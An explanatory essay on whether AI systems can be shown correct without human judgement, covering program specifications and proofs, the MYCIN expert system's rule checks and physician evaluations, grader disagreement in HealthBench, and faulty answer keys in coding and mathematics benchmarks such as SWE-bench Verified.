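# Can an AI system be proven correct without human judgement, and what would make its correctness obvious?

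## What it means to call a system correct

In computer science, a system is correct relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the system must do. The same program can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another, so the claim "this program is correct" is incomplete unless the speaker names the specification.

People have tried to establish that AI systems are correct by asking experts to judge their advice, scoring their output against lists of right answers, counting their failures in service and writing formal proofs. A formal proof is a chain of steps in a fixed logic. Because a program can check each step, such a proof might establish correctness without relying on anyone's opinion. How far it can do so depends on distinctions that programmers and medical researchers drew decades ago.

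### Programs and specifications

The best-studied specifications concern input and output. They have a condition P(x), which says which inputs x the program must handle, and a condition Q(x, y), which defines the acceptable outputs y for x. A program is partially correct if, whenever P(x) holds and the program returns some y, Q(x, y) also holds. It is totally correct if it is partially correct and always returns an output when P(x) holds. Partial correctness alone can be a very weak guarantee. A program that runs forever on every input is partially correct against every specification, because it never returns a wrong answer.

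A less trivial example is a short program that goes through 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and returns the first perfect number it finds. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The program is partially correct, but it is totally correct only if an odd perfect number exists, and as of 2023 nobody knew whether one does. No general method can remove this sort of obstacle, because termination is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will halt. Programmers still routinely prove that particular programs halt.

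Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of whole numbers and specifies only that the output list is sorted, or in symbols, that out[i] ≤ out[j] for all positions i < j. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The program also always halts, so it is totally correct. A proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, would accept a very short proof of this. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, has a variant in which a loop overwrites an array of n items with the numbers 1 to n, so the result is sorted but has nothing to do with the original items.

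The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the input's items, and this requirement is easy to state too weakly. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for a language in which people write programs together with proofs about them, first requires that a number occur in the output if and only if it occurs in the input. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a program could then return 1, 3 and drop the duplicate. The gap is deliberate, and a later exercise closes it by requiring every number to occur as often in the output as in the input, which makes the output a permutation (a reordering) of the input. The proof must also show that the program terminates. The program uses quicksort, which takes the first item as a pivot, splits the remaining items into those below the pivot and those at or above it, sorts each part in the same way and puts the pivot between them. Both parts are shorter than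 the original list, so the process must end.

For whole numbers, the two conditions allow only one output, since every list has exactly one reordering in increasing order. More complex items can have several valid orderings. If a clerk sorts a list of payments by customer name, for example, two payments from the same customer can appear in either order. A "stable" sort keeps them in their original order, but it is even more complicated to specify, according to the Washington slide. *What is a sorting function* quotes a standard textbook definition, which covers sequences of numbers, and raises the question of whether one can sort strings, sets, trees or graphs.

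The proof checker could not have detected that the condition about the items was missing, because it had only a program, a specification and a valid proof connecting them. The person who noticed knew what sorting is for. A machine could do part of this work. For example, a tool might test whether a specification allows two different outputs for the same input, and it would flag "the output is sorted" immediately. But it would also flag the specification of an ordinary, non-stable sort of payments, where the looseness may be deliberate. Deciding that the looseness is a mistake requires knowing what the user wants, which is what the specification failed to capture.

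The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave a similar example in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He imagined a program for factoring numbers, specified to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. Smith argued that the proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible, and that when they conflict there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. He wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

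This accurately describes what a proof delivers, but it understates the proof's value when the specification is far simpler than the program. The two conditions on sorted whole numbers fit on two lines that most people can understand, while a fast sorting program may be long and hard to follow, so moving one's trust from the program to those two lines is a real gain. Smith himself granted that trying to prove a program correct exposes many simple errors. His objection has more force when no short, readable specification is available.

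### Building the right system

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification, or the system itself, is what people need. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's description of verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". Preece was writing about knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from expert knowledge, often stored as if-then rules. He considers verification essentially objective but validation partly subjective, because validation requires someone to compare a formal object, such as a set of rules, with informal statements of what an expert knows.

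One of Preece's examples is a program that plans how to load vehicles. It must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the people operating the vehicle. This is a safety property, a claim that some defined bad event never happens, and a proof can address it once someone has defined "unbalanced". The buyers may also want at least 90% of the loads to come within 15% of the optimum. Checking this would be simple arithmetic if the optimal load were known, but Preece points out that determining it may be very difficult for problems of this kind. A complete and correct formal specification is rare, because users often cannot say what they want and experts cannot always explain what they know. He therefore thinks it unrealistic to rely on formal verification alone.

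Verification is less objective in practice than Preece's phrase suggests. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes how developers verify rule-based programs, largely by searching for anomalies such as conflicting rules or circular chains of rules. An anomaly may be intentional. The rule "if P, Q and R, then S" looks redundant beside "if P and Q, then S", yet developers write such pairs deliberately so that the more specific rule can carry more certainty. A person therefore has to judge which anomalies are errors. A rule can also be false without forming any pattern that a tool would detect. Preece's view holds for verification in the strict sense, which checks a system against a specification that people have already settled.

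Validation can also fail through ignorance of the world, even when everyone's intentions are clear. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. Officials assessing the threat disbelieved the alarm, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York and the system was newly installed. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would not have helped, because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would have left it out of both. He also asked whose intention a correct system is supposed to fulfil. The public wants peace, a defence department turns that into weapons systems, and eventually a technician writes a program that tells a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician meant without fulfilling what the public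 wanted.

Smith made an exception for mathematics, at least to a first approximation, because its subject matter already consists of abstract structures. A proof about numbers can't go wrong by leaving out a physical object such as the moon.

Validation has not become easier as AI systems have improved at writing code. Dickson Tsai, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, raised two open questions in the abstract of his keynote at the software-engineering conference FSE in July 2026. Once an agent gets each step right, it is still unclear how to merge many independently correct pieces of work and how to make it easy for people to review and revise what they asked for. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University, another keynote speaker, observed that most assurance methods concentrate on the code's specification and neglect the requirements for the whole system, "let alone fitness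 for purpose".

### The dilemma of the reference standard

Many AI systems have no specification that a program could check. For example, no document lists the right diagnosis for every combination of symptoms. Evaluators instead score these systems against a reference standard, or gold standard, which is a set of answers they treat as correct. If they fix the reference standard in advance for an automatically scored test, it is called an answer key.

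*Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* (Miller, 2002) quotes two medical computing researchers, Hripcsak and Wilcox, who wrote that accurate reference standards rarely exist and that "if it were easy to obtain the correct response", nobody would need the system. A system would therefore be valuable where right answers are hard to obtain, but without those answers evaluators cannot readily tell how good it is.

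Miller agreed that absolute answers are hard to find in clinical work, but he thought evaluators should look for an external standard before turning to experts. A biopsy, a laboratory test or an autopsy can settle a diagnosis. When none of these is available, researchers can follow patients for a long time, diagnose them by criteria set beforehand, and drop the cases that never resolve. Dropping those cases limits the study to diseases that eventually become evident. Researchers also cannot use published cases with known answers to learn how a system performs at the bedside, where the diagnosis is still uncertain.

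His proposal eases the dilemma because it treats "easy to obtain" as a matter of time and money. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the developers of MYCIN (an early program that advised physicians on treating infections), makes the same point with a blood test for liver disease. Researchers compare the blood test with biopsies in several patients, and if the two agree well enough, later patients may avoid the biopsy. Evaluators can likewise check a system against an expensive standard on a few cases, then rely on the system for many more. Other tasks avoid the dilemma because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number can take a long search, but multiplying the factors to check them is quick. The evaluator then needs only a specification instead of a list of answers, though the specification may accept a trivial answer, such as 1 and 14 as the factors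 of 14.

Neither route helps when later events don't show what the right answer was. For example, a patient may recover after the wrong drug or die after the best available treatment. MYCIN's developers therefore counted its advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong.

Expert judgement is an awkward standard for correctness. Miller imagines that a computer uses its stored description of lupus to generate a case with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. A panel of experts might prefer a diagnosis of Lyme disease. The best expert answer would be that the findings do not support any specific diagnosis, but Miller remarks that experts rarely say this when consulted as experts. *A Reliability Study for Evaluating Information Extraction from Radiology Reports* (Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues, 1999) estimates how reliable physicians' judgements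 of chest X-ray reports are and how many raters a standard needs. In the study, 24 physicians read the reports and judged which conditions were present. Reliability here means agreement among the physicians, so a high score would not rule out a mistake they shared.

Even with a sound reference standard, a score may mean little. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a figure such as "95% perfect" depends on which cases the evaluators chose. Their example is a program that predicts bankruptcies. By their figures, roughly 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in any given year, so a program that always answered "no bankruptcy" would be right that often while being as useless as the sorting program that returns an empty list.

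### Whether AI programs suit specifications at all

Some researchers doubted that correctness was the right aim for AI. *The role of correctness in AI* (Partridge, 1990) describes two camps, one of which feared that AI was abandoning proof and correctness, to the detriment of the field. The other held that the conventional method, in which programmers first specify a program and then prove or at least test it, runs contrary to the role of programming in AI research. A related argument was about whether a system should reach its decisions by logical proof. Valid steps would guarantee that such a decision was correct only if the stored premises were true.

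Common practice supported the second camp. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe how developers of expert systems begin with a prototype and expand it as they come to understand the decision they are modelling. They write the specification late, if at all. That is reasonable when the program's purpose is to find out what a task involves, but it is a poor excuse for lacking a specification once people depend on the program. Preece's vehicle loader suggests that some requirements can be specified early, since its owners can forbid dangerous loads long before they can define the best one. In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, Menzies and Pecheur later took a middle position, that AI systems are hard to check by conventional means but enough other methods are readily available.

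The dispute has revived with generative AI. Shaw describes generative AI as statistical rather than formal in its foundations, and concludes that any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. This seems right for results that nobody checks individually, but some results can be checked conclusively. If a system factors a number, for example, we can multiply the factors to see whether they are right, however the system found them.

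### Four questions for any claim of correctness

The same four questions apply to a diagnosis, a proof and a vehicle.

1. Who fixes the right answer? Somebody wrote the specification or chose the reference standard, and that person may have forgotten a condition or misjudged a case.
2. Who checks the check? Experts disagree, answer keys contain mistakes, and a proof checker is itself a program.
3. What ties the thing checked to the system in use? A proof about an algorithm usually ignores the memory limits of the machine that runs it, and a test on published cases leaves out the patients whose illness nobody has yet identified.
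4. Who sets the tolerable rate of failure? MYCIN's developers at first wanted most of the experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases, and then found that specialists in infectious disease scored 70 to 80% at best when their peers judged them in the same way. A proof appears to set the rate at zero, but only for the property that somebody chose to prove.

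## MYCIN: rules checked by machine, advice judged by experts

MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, chose drugs for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. It first covered bacterial infections of the blood and then meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Its medical knowledge was written as if-then rules, which a program can check for mistakes such as contradictions. Physicians had to judge whether its advice suited a particular patient, and somebody still has to decide whether approval from 75% of specialists is enough.

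### What a program can find in a set of rules

In the simplest rule-based systems, the user enters facts and the program applies every rule whose conditions those facts satisfy. It adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until no new conclusions appear. The five invented rules below are for choosing a treatment for an infection. The user enters whether the infection is bacterial and whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

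1. If the infection is bacterial, the patient needs an antibiotic.
2. If the patient needs an antibiotic, give penicillin.
3. If the infection is bacterial, give penicillin.
4. If the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not give penicillin.
5. If you give penicillin, the patient needs an antibiotic.

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines four anomalies, patterns that suggest a mistake. These five rules contain all four.

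A rule is redundant if removing it never changes the system's final advice. Rule 3 is redundant because rules 1 and 2 already lead from a bacterial infection to penicillin. A tool cannot safely delete every redundant rule at once, because rule 1 is also redundant as long as rule 3 remains, and deleting both would leave the system with no treatment for bacterial infections.

A rule base is ambivalent if some possible set of facts yields incompatible conclusions. For example, when the infection is bacterial and the patient is allergic, rule 3 recommends penicillin and rule 4 forbids it.

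Circularity means a chain of rules can lead back to its starting point. Rule 2 leads from needing an antibiotic to penicillin, and rule 5 leads from penicillin back to needing an antibiotic. A program that followed these rules without checking for loops could run forever.

A rule base is deficient if some possible set of facts yields no final advice. If the infection is not bacterial and the patient has no allergy, none of the five rules applies and the user gets no answer.

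A program can find all four anomalies without any medical knowledge because they depend only on the form of the rules, but the form isn't enough to decide how to repair them. Rule 3 may be redundant because its author forgot a second condition, in which case deleting the rule would remove the only trace of the mistake. To resolve the conflict with rule 4, someone has to decide what allergic patients should get instead.

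Other contradictions depend on what the words in the rules mean. A program can detect that "give penicillin" and "do not give penicillin" conflict without knowing what penicillin is, but it cannot tell from the words alone that "male" and "pregnant" exclude each other. Preece and colleagues rely on experts in the field to declare such combinations impermissible. Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, imagines a database of football players that lists "Joe" as both male and pregnant. If Joe is a woman called Josephine, "male" is wrong, and if he is the quarterback Joe Montana, "pregnant" is wrong. The database cannot settle which entry is wrong, because that depends on whom the name refers to.

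Checking for gaps can also take far too long. One rule base that Preece and colleagues discuss has 144 rules and 49 items of information, each with three possible values. Checking every combination would mean examining 3^49 cases, or about 2.4 × 10^23. Their program, COVER, examined about 11,000. It considered only combinations of items that the existing rules connect, starting with the smallest. COVER may therefore miss a gap if whoever wrote the rules never realised that two items matter together, since no rule would connect them.

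Programs of this kind came too late for MYCIN's early development. The first, the Rule Checker Program, appeared in 1982 for ONCOCIN, a later medical system from Stanford. MYCIN also fits the definitions imperfectly because its rules carried certainty factors, numbers for how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Preece and colleagues excluded rule bases with such numbers because the numbers' meaning is poorly defined. MYCIN's developers tested how much the numbers mattered by varying them over a wide range. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the system's decisions on the meningitis cases changed very little.

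### Rules that pass every check

Suppose that somebody rewrites the five rules and ends up with these three:

1. If the infection is bacterial and the patient is allergic to penicillin, give penicillin.
2. If the infection is bacterial and the patient is not allergic to penicillin, give erythromycin.
3. If the infection is not bacterial, give no antibiotic.

Every patient meets the conditions of exactly one rule, so the rules never contradict each other or leave a patient without advice. No rule is redundant, and the rules form no loops. But the system gives penicillin to exactly those patients who are allergic to it, because the author put the word "not" in the wrong rule.

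A physician would notice this immediately and could declare the combination of penicillin and a penicillin allergy impermissible, and a checker would then reject the rules. Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, call such requirements domain-dependent properties. For example, a diagnostic system must not ignore a life-threatening cause merely because it is unlikely. They consider consistency necessary but nearly irrelevant to whether a system is right. They argue that checking a rule base for consistency is like checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the computer to store, because a program that passes may still compute the wrong thing.

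Experts can declare only what they think of, and the most serious problem may be something missing from the rules. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter of a handbook on expert systems, describes a rule base for investment advice that is logically complete and consistent but is based only on the client's risk tolerance and discretionary income, leaving out debt, age and fixed expenses.

The handbook recommends putting each important assumption to several experts as a true-or-false question, mixed in with other questions so that they can't guess the expected answer. If experts answered by tossing coins, four would all confirm an assumption one time in 16, and seven would one time in 128. The handbook therefore treats unanimity among four experts as reasonable support. This calculation accounts only for guessing. Shared error is a bigger concern, because seven physicians who learned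 the same outdated rule from the same textbook would all confirm it. The handbook also allows developers to exclude an expert who belongs to a minority school, provided that the mainstream approach solves the problems the system is for. This makes unanimity easier to reach but doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

Morell concluded that no tool could automatically establish the correctness of an arbitrary knowledge-based system. He noted that developers could test their rules against a complete description of the field, but if they had one, they could usually use it as the knowledge base and would not need to write the rules. He allowed an exception for a description that is accurate but too slow to use.

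### The three evaluations

Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, ran the first evaluation for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows in Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed its advice on 15 patients with blood infections. Each ran one case through the program and then read printouts of the other 14. They gave the program an approval rating of just under 75%. They complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout, and they seemed to hold the program to a different and perhaps stricter standard than a human consultant. They also worked where MYCIN was developed, so their agreement with its advice might have reflected local prescribing habits.

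For the second evaluation, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five evaluators from Stanford and five from other centres, and gave them the charts of 15 patients instead of printouts. The evaluators were paid a small fee, but some took more than a year to return their forms. The team had considerably refined the rules since the first study, yet overall approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew that they were judging a computer. One objected that the program could not sense how sick the patient was, which a physician would have to see the patient to judge. By then the developers had begun to wonder whether any physician could do better than 75%.

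The third evaluation, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), addressed both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries of the cases. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

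Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that a computer was involved. The researchers asked each specialist to record their own treatment and then rate every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. There were ten prescriptions for each of ten cases, so the eight specialists made 800 judgements. In the table, "acceptable" includes the first two ratings.

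| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of eight specialists, of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
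| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |
| All prescribers | 428 of 800 (53.5%) | | 7 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, three of whom would have qualified as evaluators. The 75% in the earlier studies was the share of cases in which a majority of the experts approved, so it is comparable with the 70% here (seven cases of ten), not the 65%. The developers later remarked that infectious disease faculty received 70 to 80% at best, which fits poorly with the table, where none of the five exceeded 62.5%.

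These results support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, but not that it prescribed better, because its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that test compared all ten, including a student who scored 30%. They named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation and explained that the evaluators did not have time to judge many more. In their view, the several hundred other cases MYCIN had handled also confirmed its competence.

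### Counting the experts as right

In all three studies, MYCIN's advice counted as correct if the experts approved of it. The developers considered two alternatives that sound more objective: the organism the laboratory eventually isolated and the patient's outcome.

The developers decided not to judge MYCIN's advice by the organism the laboratory eventually identified, because MYCIN had to give its advice before anyone knew what the organism was. Suppose MYCIN chose drugs against four bacteria that were plausible causes, and the laboratory later found a rare fifth one that the experts had not expected either. The developers asked in what sense MYCIN would then have been wrong. They also rejected patient outcomes as a standard, because a patient may recover or die for reasons other than the treatment. That left the experts' approval as the standard, even when the experts were wrong.

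This is a sensible way to judge a decision made with limited information. A physician who treats the four likely causes has not made a mistake just because the cause turns out to be a fifth. But experts using this standard cannot detect an error they share with the program, and MYCIN was especially likely to share their errors because its rules came largely from the experience of infectious disease specialists.

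The objection to using outcomes also weakens as the number of patients grows. One patient's recovery is weak evidence about a prescription. But if researchers randomly assigned several hundred patients to MYCIN's advice or to ordinary care, a difference in deaths would be evidence about the advice, without anyone having to judge each prescription. Yu and colleagues left the program's effect on patients to later work.

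They used the organism as a secondary standard, in the last column of the table, and the prescribers rank differently by it. Faculty member 1, whom the specialists rated highest among the humans, missed a treatable organism in one case, while faculty member 5, rated lowest on the faculty, missed none. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, each time after prescribing penicillin alone where at least half of the specialists wanted two drugs or a different combination. It did not miss the organism in any of the three.

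The secondary standard is also flawed, because a program that gave every patient every antibiotic would get a perfect score. The physicians who treated these patients missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Unneeded drugs can cause toxic effects and further infections.

### How often the experts agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the 800 judgements in a memo that *The Problem of Evaluation* draws on. He first looked for contradictory judgements and found 37, or 4.6% of the total. In 15 of these, an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to the evaluator's own recommendation. In the other 22, an evaluator gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. One likely reason is that the forms also showed doses, which some evaluators took into account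 although they were instructed to judge only the choice of drug.

Letsinger then treated each prescriber's answer to each case as one situation, which gave 100 situations, each with votes from eight specialist evaluators. In 53 of them, three to five evaluators voted "acceptable", so neither side had two thirds of the votes. On average, two evaluators agreed on 59.1% of the situations.

Even 59.1% overstates their agreement, because two people who vote at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. MYCIN's developers did not report a kappa, but their figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that all eight evaluators accepted prescriptions at the same rate.

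1. The evaluators accepted 428 of 800 prescriptions, a rate of 0.535. They rejected the remaining 0.465.
2. Two evaluators voting at random at these rates would both accept with probability 0.535² = 0.286 and both reject with probability 0.465² = 0.216. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.502.
3. The observed agreement of 0.591 exceeds chance by 0.089. The largest possible excess is 1 − 0.502 = 0.498.
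4. Kappa is therefore 0.089 / 0.498, or about 0.18.

If the evaluators' acceptance rates differed, chance agreement would be slightly lower and kappa slightly higher. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the prescribers' mean score as 0.585, but the published table implies 0.535. Using the higher figure would put kappa at about 0.16, which hardly changes the conclusion. Random voting would also have left about 70 of the 100 situations undecided, compared with the actual 53.

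Letsinger looked for the source of the disagreement and found that it was not concentrated in a few unusual cases or prescribers. Some evaluators were more lenient than others, but pairs with similar leniency agreed no more often than other pairs. He found faint signs of two schools of thought, but these explained little of the disagreement, and one evaluator agreed with both schools more often than average.

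Even when kappa is low, averaging 80 noisy judgements can separate a medical student at 30% from a specialist at 60%. But the judgements cannot certify a particular prescription, because a different specialist might well have voted the other way. Yu and colleagues had also chosen difficult cases, and expected more consensus on routine ones. Much of the disagreement concerned treatments that none of the evaluators had recommended themselves.

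Letsinger also used the evaluators' judgements to score the evaluators themselves. When an evaluator's own treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, he counted how many of the other seven evaluators had accepted it. The evaluators averaged 69.9% by this measure, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN, the best prescriber in the published table. They may have had an advantage, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before choosing their own treatments. Still, the result limits the claim that MYCIN outperformed the humans, because it outscored nine prescriptions from one region, and perhaps four of the eight outside specialists would have outscored it.

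### How badly it could fail

An approval rating measures how often a system does well. In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby (1988) argued that for many systems the important question is instead "how badly can it fail?" Some failures are so harmful that no number of good results makes up for them. He added that software engineers were still debating whether the best techniques for showing that ordinary software works well are also the best for showing that it cannot fail badly.

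The meningitis study illustrates his point. Its evaluators put every prescription they rejected into a single category, "not acceptable". Giving penicillin alone where most specialists preferred two drugs counted the same as leaving tuberculous meningitis untreated. A prescriber who made a few catastrophic errors could therefore have scored higher than one who made many harmless departures from the usual choice.

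The last column of the table comes closer to Rushby's question. Five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism concerned the same case of tuberculous meningitis, for which the prescribers chose ineffective drugs or none. MYCIN missed none, but ten cases are very few to judge by. A program that missed a treatable organism in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of missing none in ten.

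His question also shows where automatic checking is most useful. Specialists could not agree on the best drug for these patients, but they would probably all agree that a system must never prescribe a lethal dose or give penicillin to someone with a known allergy. An expert can write such a prohibition as a rule, and a program can then search for any combination of facts that would break it, covering combinations that no panel of physicians would have time to review. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* describes such a checker in EVA, a tool the Lockheed Corporation began developing in the 1980s. The checker covers only the prohibitions somebody has written and relies on the facts the user enters, so it would not prevent a penicillin prescription if the patient's allergy were missing from the record.

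### Physicians grading language models

Modern language models have no readable rule base to search for anomalies, so their evaluators rely even more on judging the advice. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, divides this judgement into smaller parts. A physician reads a conversation about health, a model's reply and one written criterion, then marks whether the reply meets the criterion. Each criterion is a small specification in ordinary language, for example that the reply should ask for missing information or send someone to hospital in an emergency.

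In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Each case was one reply and one criterion, typically graded by two physicians. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

This seems much better than MYCIN's evaluators, who disagreed about 41% of the time, but two physicians who each say "met" 77% of the time would agree by chance about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). If we treat every case as having two graders, kappa is about 0.36, again a rough estimate from published totals. That is twice MYCIN's kappa, although marking one criterion is a narrower task than judging a whole prescription for a difficult patient. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports a kappa of 0.512 for two physicians who graded the same 911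 items, but their scores for whole cases differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where full marks are 1.

Physicians also disagree about physical evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. A biopsy is more objective than a panel's opinion, but a pathologist still has to interpret it.

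The disagreement in HealthBench is as hard to trace as the disagreement Letsinger studied. Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case, or on physicians who might mark the same case differently another day. Removing the votes of seven unusually lenient or strict physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Training the graders better would therefore probably not help much, unless it changed how they read particular cases.

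Clearer, more complete questions might reduce disagreement among physicians a little. A separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty, perhaps surprisingly, made no detectable difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty when medicine has no answer, but fill in missing details in different ways. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

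Another proposal, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to Mutisya and colleagues, is to grade against published clinical guidelines instead of individual opinion. Experts write guidelines too, and guidelines can be wrong or fail to cover an unusual patient. But they are dated and versioned, so anyone can see which standard an evaluator used and what changed between versions.

Evaluators have also begun to replace the physicians with language models. *HealthBench* used GPT-4.1 as a grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. *JHealthBench-L* compares nine candidate models with answers adjudicated from physicians' marks, and uses the agreement between its two physicians as the reference line. Such comparisons can show that a model grades like a physician but not that it grades better, because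 a model that corrected the physicians' mistakes would score lower for each correction.

Dividing advice into criteria does let evaluators examine separately the failures that would have worried Rushby. Failing to send a patient with an emergency to hospital is a far worse mistake than hedging too much, and HealthBench has criteria for both. The physicians disagreed in 19.2% of the cases about hedging and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

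## Coding and mathematics benchmarks with wrong answer keys

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores, and developers use them to measure much of AI's progress. In coding, a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which are short programs that run the new code and check the result. In mathematics, an answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key. Code and mathematics seem to avoid the disagreements among physicians, because anyone can run a program or compare two numbers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes mathematics as one of the clearest tests of AI reasoning, partly because "answers can be verified automatically".

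Automatic scoring costs less than a panel of experts and applies the same standard to every solution. But somebody has to write the task and the tests or answer key, and the program repeats any mistake they make for every model it scores.

### Where people judge in a coding task

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The scoring program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix is correct. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the fix has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its fix must pass all of them.

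OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that Pyreverse, the part of Pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show that a certain variable was a string. A developer's fix added a new function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions this function, so a model could make Pyreverse draw the diagram the user wanted and still fail, because the tests stop with an error if they cannot find `get_annotation`.

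Several people had made judgements before any model attempted this task. The user decided what was wrong and how to describe it, and the developer chose one of many possible fixes and wrote tests for it. The benchmark's makers then decided that the issue and the tests made a fair task. The developer's tests were reasonable for checking one change to one project. They became faulty only when the makers reused them as a specification for every possible solution, which made them too strong because they can reject correct fixes that differ from the developer's. The sorting specification had the opposite fault, since it was weak enough to accept an empty list.

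### How many coding tasks are faulty

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

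OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint example. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

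OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for their high failure rate, and models often fail tasks with unfair tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole set. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362. Those 362 are unlikely to include impossible tasks, because o3 solved them consistently, but their tests could still fail a correct solution that differed from o3's or pass an incorrect one.

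An audit that begins with failures is poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review solutions that SWE-bench's scoring program had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered only three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 tasks, and a maintainer can reject working code because it is badly written. The study is therefore better evidence that passing the tests is not enough to satisfy maintainers than that the solutions were incorrect.

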